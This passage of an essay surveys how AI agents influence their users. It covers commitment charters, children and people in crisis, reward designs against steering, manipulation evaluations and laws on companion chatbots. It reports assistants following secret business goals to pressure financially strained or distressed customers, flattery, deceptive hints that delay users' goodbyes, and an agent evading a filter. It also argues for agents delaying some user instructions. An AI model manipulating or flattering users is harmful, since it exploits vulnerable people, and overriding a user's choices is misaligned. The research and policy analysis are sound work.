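Schrage proposes a charter, a standing set of instructions that a person writes when calm. His sample charter, for a finance chief, forbids the agent to treat the latest instruction as automatically superior to earlier commitments. When the two conflict, the agent asks which assumption, criterion of success, constraint or trade-off has changed. Alice might answer that her doctor has corrected the diagnosis, or that she is stuck at an airport where nothing else is open. If she says only that she doesn't care tonight, the agent points out that nothing has changed.

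This is a sensible way to tell a revision from a lapse, but the agent still has to decide whether to order the burger. Schrage writes that the agent neither complies nor refuses when it records a conflict, but for a hungry user this amounts to refusing for now. He reports no trial of the idea, and accepts that constant deliberation about which self is in charge could displace much of what people value in life.

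In Alice's case, the agent should probably remind her of the rule, ask once what has changed, wait perhaps twenty minutes and then order if she still wants it. Refusing by mistake would insult an adult over her choice of dinner, whereas ordering by mistake would only give her one bad meal. Refusal is not that drastic either, because she can phone the restaurant herself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar point about two people, Rita and Robert. If Rita binds herself through an assistant, Robert may feel coerced because he has fewer options, unless he can bypass the assistant. Alice in March is in Robert's position, and a rule that she can bypass with some effort seems a fair compromise between his position and Rita's.

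An agent should bind a user more firmly only when the stakes are higher and the terms clearer. Odysseus faced death, expected the danger to pass within hours and told his crew in advance to ignore his pleas. A gambler who asks an agent to block transfers to casinos for six months is in a similar position, and the agent should resist his requests to lift the block for much longer than it should resist Alice.

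The answer also changes if the agent helped to change Alice's mind. If it has spent two months soothing her worries about her health, or if its maker earns a commission on deliveries, her new instruction is weak evidence that she decided freely. The agent should then give more weight to the January rule, and she should hear about the soothing or the commission before she decides.

### Children

Children can't give the consent that adults can, and their parents' consent only partly replaces it. A parent can approve a reading tutor but may not know that the tutor also tells the child it missed her. Children's preferences are still forming, so an agent that talks to a child every day will help shape them whatever it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a proposal that children need a different theory of wellbeing from adults, and desire theories seem a particularly poor guide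 to what is good for a six-year-old.

Disclosure also protects children less. Bhat and Long review research in which children attributed feelings and relationships to AI even when they understood that it was "just a machine". Toddlers treated robots as peers, looked after them and became upset when the robots failed.

When the user is a child, benefit has to provide more of the justification than it does for an adult. Hard paternalism is often acceptable, as when adults rightly make children go to school. The danger is that developers could then do whatever they judge to be beneficial. Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices that the children will later be entitled to make. An agent that teaches fractions or helps a child apologise to a friend opens up choices, but one that makes itself the child's closest confidant may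 close some off. Parents, inspectors and other pupils can see how schools shape children, and an agent for children should be at least as open to inspection.

Novakovic describes the death by suicide of Sewell Seltzer III, a 14-year-old who had become attached to a companion chatbot on Character.AI. He had talked to it for hours a day and withdrawn from his hobbies and friends. His mother sued the company and Google, which denied responsibility. One case can't show how often such attachments do harm, or how much the chatbot contributed to this death. But the boy said he felt happier and more connected with the chatbot than with people, so measuring his satisfaction would not have revealed a problem.

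### People in crisis

An adult in a panic, a manic episode or acute grief may lack the capacity for some decisions while keeping it for others. Soft paternalism can justify an agent slowing its replies, helping the person steady their breathing or leaving a distressing detail for later, even though nobody asked it to, because the person needs to be calmer before they can decide. The agent should stop managing the person's state once they no longer need this, and it should bring in people who can help. It shouldn't lie, for example by claiming that an ambulance is on its way when nobody has called one.

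Some people can consent in advance. In a *Ulysses contract*, a person with a recurring mental illness states, while well, how others should treat them during an episode, even if they object at the time. For example, a woman with bipolar disorder might tell her agent to call her sister if she stops sleeping and starts making large purchases at night. The agent has more reason to follow this instruction than Alice's rule, because an episode can impair the ability to decide in a way that wanting a burger doesn't.

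The agent will sometimes misjudge who is in crisis, because it reads emotions unreliably and because people in distress may still be capable of making their own decisions. A woman who writes in frantic fragments that her husband has been following her may be ill or may be right. If the agent's main aim is to calm her, it will treat her fear as the problem in either case. It should instead ask whether she is safe and help her reach someone who can find out what is happening.

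## Designing agents without a reason to steer people

An agent that is rewarded when a frightened user calms down will tend to treat the fear itself as the problem. Developers can try to remove this incentive by changing what the agent is scored on, or they can keep the scoring and test how the agent affects people. Researchers have tried the first approach mainly in simulation. The second is in use, and Google DeepMind has published results from one such test alongside a new model.

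### Scoring a reply as if the person had not changed

The most fully worked-out way to change the score is Farquhar and colleagues' *path-specific objective*. The designer first marks part of the world as delicate. For the assistant that reviews a savings plan, this would be the user's satisfaction. The designer then picks a baseline action, such as a plain correction, and estimates how satisfaction would change after it. Training scores every possible reply by its real effects on everything else, but treats satisfaction as if it had changed as estimated for the baseline action.

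Let U be the total reward, a the agent's action, b the baseline action, and Z_a how the delicate state changes after a. An ordinary agent maximises U(a, Z_a), while this one maximises U(a, Z_b). Z_b doesn't depend on the agent's action, so the agent can't raise its score by changing the delicate state.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate and training holds it at "on the path", the short way scores nothing and pushing doesn't help, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent notices and takes the short way, and has no reason to pull them out.

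The same indifference appears in the savings example, where a second task is worth 8 if the user brings it. Suppose the baseline is a blunt correction, after which 40 per cent of users return, and a third possible reply is a kind correction that takes a little longer to reach the point. The numbers for this reply are also invented.

| Reply | Task value | Chance that the user returns | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
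|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 8 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Flattery | 4 | 1 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Kind correction | 7.8 | 0.9 | 15.0 | 11.0 |

When the agent can choose only between flattery and blunt correction, the ordinary objective favours flattery and the path-specific one favours correction, as intended. When kind correction is also available, the ordinary objective favours it, and it seems the best reply for the user. The path-specific objective still favours blunt correction, which scores 11.2 against 11.0 for kind correction. The method removes the agent's reason to flatter, but it also removes the agent's reason to be kind when kindness does no harm.

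A developer could restore some of this kindness by rewarding courtesy in the text itself, as judged by someone who doesn't know how the user reacted. In this example, any bonus above 0.2 is enough. The agent would then be courteous because courtesy is part of its task, though the developer would have to define courtesy so that burying a correction in praise doesn't count.

The choice of baseline makes no difference to the ranking here, because fixing the chance of return at any value p adds 8p to every score. The choice matters when the value of later actions depends on the delicate state. If the designer of the ice-cream agent wrongly assumed the person was in the river, the agent would keep trying a blocked path. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the baseline. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designer trusts. A designer who can't do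 that can use a rule for how the state usually changes, or freeze the state at its present value.

Deciding what to mark as delicate is harder. A correction helps only if it changes what the user believes about the plan. If the designer marked the user's beliefs as delicate too and the reward depended on the user fixing the plan, the agent would earn no extra reward for correcting the mistake. Likewise, a tutor trained this way would have no incentive to teach. The designer has to protect satisfaction while leaving some beliefs open to influence, and in a real person the two are hard to separate. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of drawing the causal graph among the method's limits, along with the difficulty of observing psychological states and the moral choice of which ones count as delicate.

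The path-specific score is also hard to measure. Nobody can run an experiment in which a user receives flattery but feels as if they had received a correction. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single step, experiments can't determine the effects needed to calculate the score. A developer therefore needs a simulation or further assumptions, so the protection depends on how well a simulated user resembles a real one.

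In a recommender simulation, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. None stopped the drift built into the simulation, because the method prevents deliberate steering but doesn't limit side effects.

### Penalising the change itself

A penalty for changing people's preferences also applies to changes that an agent causes as a side effect. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a company should predict how a recommender will change people's preferences before releasing it.

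To forecast how people's preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet, researchers start with records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. They train a neural network to infer each person's likely preferences from this history, and check how well the inferred preferences predict the person's next choice. They then have the new recommender offer a simulated person a list of items, use the network to predict a choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

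The forecast doesn't show which changes in preferences are bad. Carroll and colleagues name two "safe" ways for preferences to develop that they are willing to trust, rather than defining bad changes. In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, which they call natural, preferences develop as they would if the person saw random recommendations. The penalised recommender earns reward for items that suit the person's current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally. It therefore gains less from changing someone's taste if the items it then shows wouldn't have suited their initial preferences.

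They tested the idea on simulated users who became more predictable, and so easier to engage, if their preferences shifted to certain points. The table gives the average total score under each standard.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
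| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty had the most engaged users, but the items they chose had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The penalty largely fixed this, but it reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, though it would matter to a company that sells advertising. The rise in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum.

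Those figures assume perfect knowledge of how the users change. When the researchers relied on the neural network's forecasts instead, they still ranked the penalised system above the other but underestimated the problem, putting the unpenalised recommender's sum at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A company using such forecasts might therefore rank two systems correctly and still approve one it should reject.

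The result depends heavily on which changes count as safe. Random recommendations change people too, and nobody has shown that those changes are good. The penalty also applies to welcome changes the designer failed to list, so a recommender would lose points if it introduced someone to cooking and they came to love it. Carroll and colleagues later found cases where serving initial or natural preferences goes wrong, as with Derek and his poetry. For a conversational assistant, it isn't clear what would replace the random recommender, since random replies are useless.

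The simulation was also set up so that a long-term recommender would benefit from changing people. The result shows that the penalty can work when a recommender has this incentive, but not how often real recommenders have it.

### Measures that need no causal model

Most developers can't draw a reliable causal graph of their users. The simplest alternative is to keep estimates of trust, mood and satisfaction out of the reward. The assistant may still use them to interpret a message, but it gets no reward when a classifier rates the user as happier. This removes the most direct incentive to flatter, and helps with the rating problems that safety training failed to fix. The developer loses a source of information, though staff can still read complaints and look for faults.

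Removing satisfaction from the reward fails when satisfaction affects something still in the reward, as when the agent flattered the user to win a second task. A shorter planning horizon would remove the reason to flatter but make the agent neglect later harm. The company also has to avoid using satisfaction and retention to choose which version it releases.

Another option is to set a limit on a mental state, such as the user's distress. The agent does the task as well as it can while keeping distress below that limit. It gains nothing by reducing distress further, so it has no reason to keep soothing a user who is already below the limit.

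The minimum satisfaction a developer requires can determine whether the agent corrects users or flatters them. In a single conversation, the honest correction had a task value of 8 and a satisfaction of 5, while flattery had a task value of 4 and a satisfaction of 9. If the rule requires a satisfaction of at least 4, both replies are allowed and the agent corrects the mistake. If it requires at least 6, only flattery is allowed. A classifier that underestimates satisfaction by two points also rules out the correction under the first rule, because the correction appears to score 3.

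Such misreadings are likely because most of the measures Krzemińska and colleagues tested were too unstable to describe one user at one moment. A developer could instead apply a limit to averages, for example by investigating a new version if average distress rises across thousands of conversations.

When someone is obviously distressed, a fixed response seems safer than rewarding the agent for lowering a distress score. The agent could stop the task, say why and offer to connect the person with someone who can help. But if stopping means losing the reward for the task, the agent gains by soothing the person just enough to avoid the handover. The developer should therefore give a handover roughly the reward the agent would have earned by continuing. Too large a reward would give the agent a reason to upset people.

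Designers can base limits on trust on how users behave instead of guessing how they feel. If someone approves twenty drafts, each within seconds of receiving it, a writing assistant could require a separate confirmation before sending the next. This would annoy people who had checked the drafts, and some users would click through the confirmation just as quickly.

### Showing people what the system has inferred

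Users can correct what a system has inferred about them if they can see it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a prototype that displays a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status beside the conversation.

The researchers read the estimates from the chatbot's internal activity rather than asking it, because language models explain themselves unreliably. They used an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, and generated thousands of conversations in which language models played different kinds of users. They trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to recognise each kind of user from the chatbot's internal activity. To let users change an estimate, they added a pattern to that activity that pushed the estimate toward the chosen value.

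The edits changed the answers, sometimes oddly. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it falsely claimed there were no direct flights. A visible user model can help expose this kind of error, because a user who saw only the second answer would have no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

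Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. The dashboard's estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women. Participants wanted to see the estimates (6.11 on a seven-point scale) and to use the controls (6.00).

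Ten participants linked their trust to the accuracy of the chatbot's estimates, and it rose when the estimates were right. Trust often fell when participants discovered stereotyping. Three people got longer or more detailed answers after telling the chatbot that they were men. When another set his status to low, the chatbot shortened his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. These changes in trust look healthier than those produced by a confident tone, because they followed evidence about how the chatbot behaved.

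The display has drawbacks. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. One pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to mark their own status as low to correct the system. Krzemińska and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew that a system was analysing them stopped responding spontaneously and adjusted how they wrote. Showing users the system's reading of their mood could therefore make that reading less accurate.

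The participants were mostly students or researchers, and the model is now old. More importantly, the dashboard showed demographic traits, which people know about themselves. A user shown "anxious, 80 per cent" may not know whether to correct the figure, and reading it may make them more anxious. Information about the user doesn't reveal what the agent is trying to achieve, since even a flattering assistant could show an accurate estimate of its user's satisfaction. A more useful display would also show whether the system's reward or its operator's instructions favour a particular choice.

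### Changing one sentence

Outsiders can test a system without seeing inside it by sending it two nearly identical messages. *SWAY* (2026) uses pairs that differ only in the user's stance and measures how much more often a model takes a position when the user leans toward that position than when the user leans away from it. *SyPS* (2026) adds emotional pressure to an otherwise identical request, such as a statement that the user feels upset and overwhelmed.

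*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for agents that serve a business. It examines what happens when a company secretly instructs its assistant to promote one option and the customer reveals a weakness. For example, an airline customer has to choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund and says that money is extremely tight. Without the secret instruction, the assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

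The researchers built 540 everyday choices, each with two options. For each choice, they asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend, and kept the choice only if at least 80 per cent of the model's clear answers agreed. They then gave the model the other option as its secret goal. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". Two language models judged whether each reply used the customer's situation to push them towards an option.

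The measure is how much more the secret goal increases exploitative replies to customers short of money than to other customers. In a hypothetical example, the goal raises the share of exploitative replies from 1 to 15 per cent for customers short of money and from 1 to 5 per cent for the others. These are increases of 14 and 4 points, so the targeting effect is 10 points. Subtracting the second increase from the first removes the effect that the goal has on both groups.

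Across nine open models with a plainly stated goal, customers under financial strain received 10.4 points more pressure and those in distress 6.7 points more. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to received no detectable extra pressure. Those who said they didn't understand the subject received 3.4 points less than those who said they did, perhaps because an assistant can also use a customer's claim to expertise to persuade them. Twelve of the 15 models in the full study targeted distress or financial strain. GPT-6.1-sol barely followed the secret goals, promoting the company's option in at most 2.1 per cent of replies, while the Gemini models followed a plainly stated goal in more than 86 per cent. Giving a model a business goal therefore doesn't inevitably lead it to exploit customers.

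Paired tests are cheap and need no human subjects, but they find only the weaknesses that someone thought to include. They also require control over the customer's message, which an auditor reading real complaints doesn't have. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors for that situation that recognised exploitative replies with 79 per cent accuracy. General-purpose language models averaged at most 62 per cent, where guessing would get 50. Even 79 per cent would be a weak basis for accusations. If 5 per cent of an assistant's replies were exploitative and the detector had the same error rate on exploitative and acceptable replies, only about one in six flagged replies would be exploitative.

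A paired test can also mislead if the tester assumes that equal treatment is good treatment. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without information about the user, the model rated the advice safe, at about 5 out of 7. Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same replies about 3, or somewhat unsafe. The researchers didn't check these ratings against a large set of human judgements, so the drop is more credible than its size. Someone with heavy debts may need a different answer from someone without them, and a system that ignored the debts would pass a test for targeting while failing that person. The tester has to check whether the difference between two answers serves the user.

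### Testing on people

Comparing texts can't show whether they influenced anyone. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser was neutral, had a hidden objective, or had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. The hidden objective alone could be as effective as the objective combined with the tactics. According to Jiang and colleagues, a hidden objective made people's odds of picking the worse option five to eight times higher. People still found the advisers helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have caught the problem.

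*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes a much larger evaluation by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants gave their opinion before and after learning more about the topic. A third of them read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal and, for half of them, instructions to use manipulative techniques. Participants could then act on their views, for example by giving up part of a $3 bonus to support a campaign. The researchers explained afterwards that the campaign was fictitious.

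In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained manipulative cues when the researchers instructed it to use them. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone, 8.8 per cent still did. Yet the two versions often didn't differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

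This is a problem for any safeguard that counts manipulative phrases, because a developer could improve the count by training away appeals to guilt without making the model any less able to move people toward a hidden goal. Measuring only the effect on people can also mislead, because the study's measure of success included people who were persuaded by honest arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure the model's behaviour and its effect on people separately.

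The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where the version with only a hidden goal strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Passing such a test in one country or on one subject is therefore weak evidence about another. Each new test needs thousands of participants, and researchers can't ethically cause anyone serious harm to find out whether a model would do so.

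### Following users for months

Participants in the Google DeepMind study who talked to the model did so only once. An agent that has interacted with someone for a year might not need manipulative cues to steer them. Short tests can also miss changes like those in the four-week trial of warm and distant chatbots, where people grew more attached to the warm versions even as they found them less appealing.

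A company could follow users for longer by asking for volunteers and randomly keeping some of them on an earlier version of the assistant. After three and six months, it could compare the groups on measures that don't depend on whether users like the assistant, such as how often they catch its mistakes, whether they still see their friends and whether their savings plans worked. This would reveal changes too slow to see in a single conversation, including those that nobody designed and training didn't reward.

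Such a study would also be slow and intrusive. The company may have replaced the model before the results arrive, and would have to collect information about people's lives that many would rather not share. Dropouts could skew the results, because the people who leave may be the ones the model harmed most, or the ones who found they no longer needed an assistant.

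## Rules set by developers and by law

A six-month study of whether an assistant leaves people better off is expensive, and the company that pays for it may not like the results. Rules therefore partly determine whether anyone runs such studies or limits how agents influence their users. Developers set some of these rules for themselves and legislatures set others, though most of the recent laws protect only children.

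### What three developers have written

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version says that an assistant shouldn't agree to everything "like a sycophant" and may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's interests. The Decoder quotes the Spec's warning against becoming "a sponge that doles out praise". The Spec also tells the assistant not to mislead people by leaving out important facts and not to steer them toward an agenda of its own. Later that year, one revision told models not to treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal in itself, and another told them not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The Spec still allows empathy and encouragement, and users can ask for a gentler or blunter tone.

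Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, forbids flattery, white lies and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It says that Claude shouldn't try to increase engagement or reliance, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Companies that build products on Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The constitution does allow reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. It can also give emotional support to someone who wants it, while showing an interest in their other sources of support.

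Anthropic generally prefers judgement to strict rules, but accepts in its constitution that rules are better when errors could do serious harm or when judgement may not be robust enough. By that standard, flattery seems a good candidate for a strict rule, because training on users' ratings can weaken the judgement that is supposed to prevent it. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object that the constitution doesn't define its ethical terms, and recommend basing them on human rights law.

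Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe harm from very capable models and treats manipulation as something a malicious person might use a model to do. It defines what it calls an exploratory threshold for a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. It doesn't discuss what a model may do to a user's mood for the user's own good. Google says that its other practices deal with other risks, so the framework's omission of flattery doesn't mean that the company permits it.

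The framework is the most detailed of the three about testing. Google runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model. If the results pass an alert threshold, staff assess how close the model is to the dangerous level and plan a response. If the model has reached that level, Google must prepare a safety case, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before release. That body may consider whether competitors already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, the framework also has a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation, so a model that did moderate harm to many users could stay below the only level that applies.

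None of these documents gives an outsider the power to stop a release. Google involves external experts "as needed", and frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests before releases. Anthropic publishes results from its own tests of sycophancy and conversations about self-harm. Its researchers have also published a scale for rating the severity of attachment, dependence and distorted beliefs. A release rule could be based on this scale, but publishing it doesn't commit the company to withholding a model that scores badly.

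A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. Anthropic says that the constitution directly shapes training but that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to it. Publishing the rules is useful mainly because outsiders can then tell whether a behaviour was intended. OpenAI similarly says it publishes the Spec because people need to be able to question how an AI treats them. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 was easier to criticise because OpenAI had already written that its assistant shouldn't flatter.

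### The European Union's bans

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation of adults as well as children. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a practice only if it meets all three of the article's main elements.

The first is the *technique*, which must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 cover a system that has learned manipulative techniques by itself, for example by gaming human feedback during training, even though "purposefully" suggests that somebody has to intend the manipulation. On this reading, the Act could cover a model like the one trained on ratings from simulated therapy users.

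The second element is *distortion of behaviour*. The technique must have the objective or the effect of appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Making a user fonder of an assistant counts only if it changes a decision. In the *Selection* case, the four one-sided facts would probably meet this element if the woman renewed her subscription because of them.

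The third is *significant harm*, which the practice must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, to the person or to others. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. An overpriced subscription probably wouldn't qualify. According to the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking isn't likely to cause significant harm either, even if stopping is unpleasant. The ban therefore allows hidden influence that benefits people, whether or not they agreed to it. Anyone who thinks manipulation wrongs people even when it helps them will find this too permissive.

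Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use, though it still requires the distortion and the harm. Loneliness and grief aren't listed, so a companion app that exploits a lonely adult may escape this ban unless the loneliness comes with something like poverty or disability.

Companies that breach either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the elements of each ban mean.

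The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. According to the guidelines, this includes analysing how someone types, but not the meaning of what they write. A school's tutoring program may therefore infer a pupil's frustration from her words but not from her voice. A call centre may use voice to track anger in its customers but not in its employees. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk and requires companies to tell people about it. A text assistant can estimate and manage its user's mood without triggering any of these provisions.

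### California, New York and China

California passed an early law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025. ETO's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* lists its main duties. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is artificial. The operator must also have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must provide reminders to take a break and prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue, for at least $1,000 in damages according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

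In September 2026, California enacted Adam's Law, which replaced the duties toward minors with a much longer list. The law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI, which supported the bill. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming to feel emotion, or giving praise "disproportionate to the context". Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use the chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications or, in most cases, lasting memory. Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

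New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state already required companion apps to refer suicidal users to help and, as WSHU (2025) reported, to remind all users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. The printed bill for the new law, New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors. A chatbot may not suggest that it is alive or feels human emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, or "engage in flattery or sycophancy". It may not ask about the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what the user wrote.

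The law covers nearly any general chatbot, because its definition includes every generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language. It exempts narrow tools, such as a customer service bot that can't discuss anything else. An operator must also check users' ages before providing the twelve features. The operator may accept a user's unverified claim to be a child, but not a claim to be an adult.

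Some of these bans would block ordinary help. Suppose a 12-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she is allergic to peanuts and asks it for a biscuit recipe the next day. The law forbids using health information from an earlier session, so the chatbot would apparently have to ignore the allergy unless she mentioned it again. If she asked for help with fractions and her message suggested that someone had frightened her, an unprompted question about how she felt might also be unlawful. The attorney general can make rules to carry out the law and will probably need to address cases like these.

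China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025 was unusual because it addressed the purpose of a design. It would have barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It would also have required them to estimate users' emotions and degree of dependence, intervene in extreme cases, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft therefore required emotion inference, some kinds of which the EU restricts. Repeated estimates from the same conversation can vary considerably, so an operator that followed such a rule would sometimes interrupt people who were fine and miss others who were not. Operators' current duties to users depend on the final wording of the rules.

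### A companion that discourages goodbyes

Suppose a companion app has learned two ways to respond when a user says goodbye: begging ("I need you, please don't go") and falsely hinting that it has more to say ("before you go, there's one more thing"). In the experiment on farewells, the hint kept people longer than begging did and put them off much less.

The hint is deceptive, so the technique element of Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act seems easy to meet. The person also stays when they had decided to leave, although a court might doubt that a moment's curiosity appreciably impairs anyone's judgement. Significant harm is harder to show. The hint's average delay of 82 seconds is trivial, and even if it happened every night for a year, the total would be a little over eight hours, which is still hard to call significant. The case becomes much stronger if the replies are part of a pattern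 that makes someone dependent. The Commission's guidelines mention a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. If the user is a child, Article 5(1)(b) would remove the argument about technique, but likely harm would still have to be shown.

The other rules give different results.

| Rule | Begging | Hinting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned only if it distorts a decision and significant harm is likely | The same, though deception is easier to show |
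| New York's new law, for minors | Banned, as an emotional appeal | Not clearly banned |
| Adam's Law, for children | Operator must take measures against it | Probably the same, if a hint counts as discouraging a break |
| China's 2025 draft | Service must stop promptly when the user asks to leave | The same |
| Claude's constitution | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Conflicts with its section on emotional reliance | Conflicts with its rule against misleading users |
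| Google's framework | Not covered | Not covered |

New York's law shows the weakness of banning a list of tactics. It bans begging, which users resent, but may allow hinting, which is more effective. A developer could filter out begging and keep training the app on time spent, which would reward hinting. The simulated booking agent got around its filter in much the same way. China's draft is simpler and harder to evade because it requires the service to stop, regardless of what the agent would otherwise say next.

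### Enforcement so far

Regulators have acted against companion apps mainly under older privacy and consumer protection laws. Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika from using Italians' data in February 2023, partly because it was concerned that an app that intervenes in people's moods could harm children and emotionally fragile users. In 2025 it fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million for processing personal data without a proper legal basis, giving users inadequate information about that processing and failing to verify their ages. The authority could prove these violations without measuring the app's effect on users' moods.

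In the United States, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project alleged in a January 2025 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission that Replika used deceptive marketing and a design that encouraged emotional dependence. The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints. That September, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from engagement. It issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing the companies of breaking the law. The question about engagement is useful because the answers could reveal an incentive that no transcript would show.

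Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press report, says eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that its chatbot harmed children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents in these cases, they may reveal more about how the company chooses its models than the disclosure laws do. New York's new law has larger penalties, up to $25,000 per violation, and lets the attorney general seek the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. California's penalties go up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and families can sue over some violations if a child suffers actual harm.

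### Rules about what the agent is rewarded for

Very few of these rules address the reward used to train the agent. Some require notices that a chatbot is artificial, which leave it as persuasive as it was. Others ban features such as simulated emotion or flattery, or require age checks, which determine who gets the protection. An agent trained to keep people talking could comply with all of these rules and still choose its replies to prolong the conversation.

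In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version of SB 243 that would have required chatbot operators to take reasonable steps against manipulative "engagement-maximizing strategies", including rewards at unpredictable intervals, as in slot machines, and encouragement to use the chatbot more. The final law does not include this duty. A September analysis for the California Legislature listed the notice that a chatbot is artificial as the bill's first major provision. It also recorded that amendments had replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and that the bill had lost some of its support as a result.

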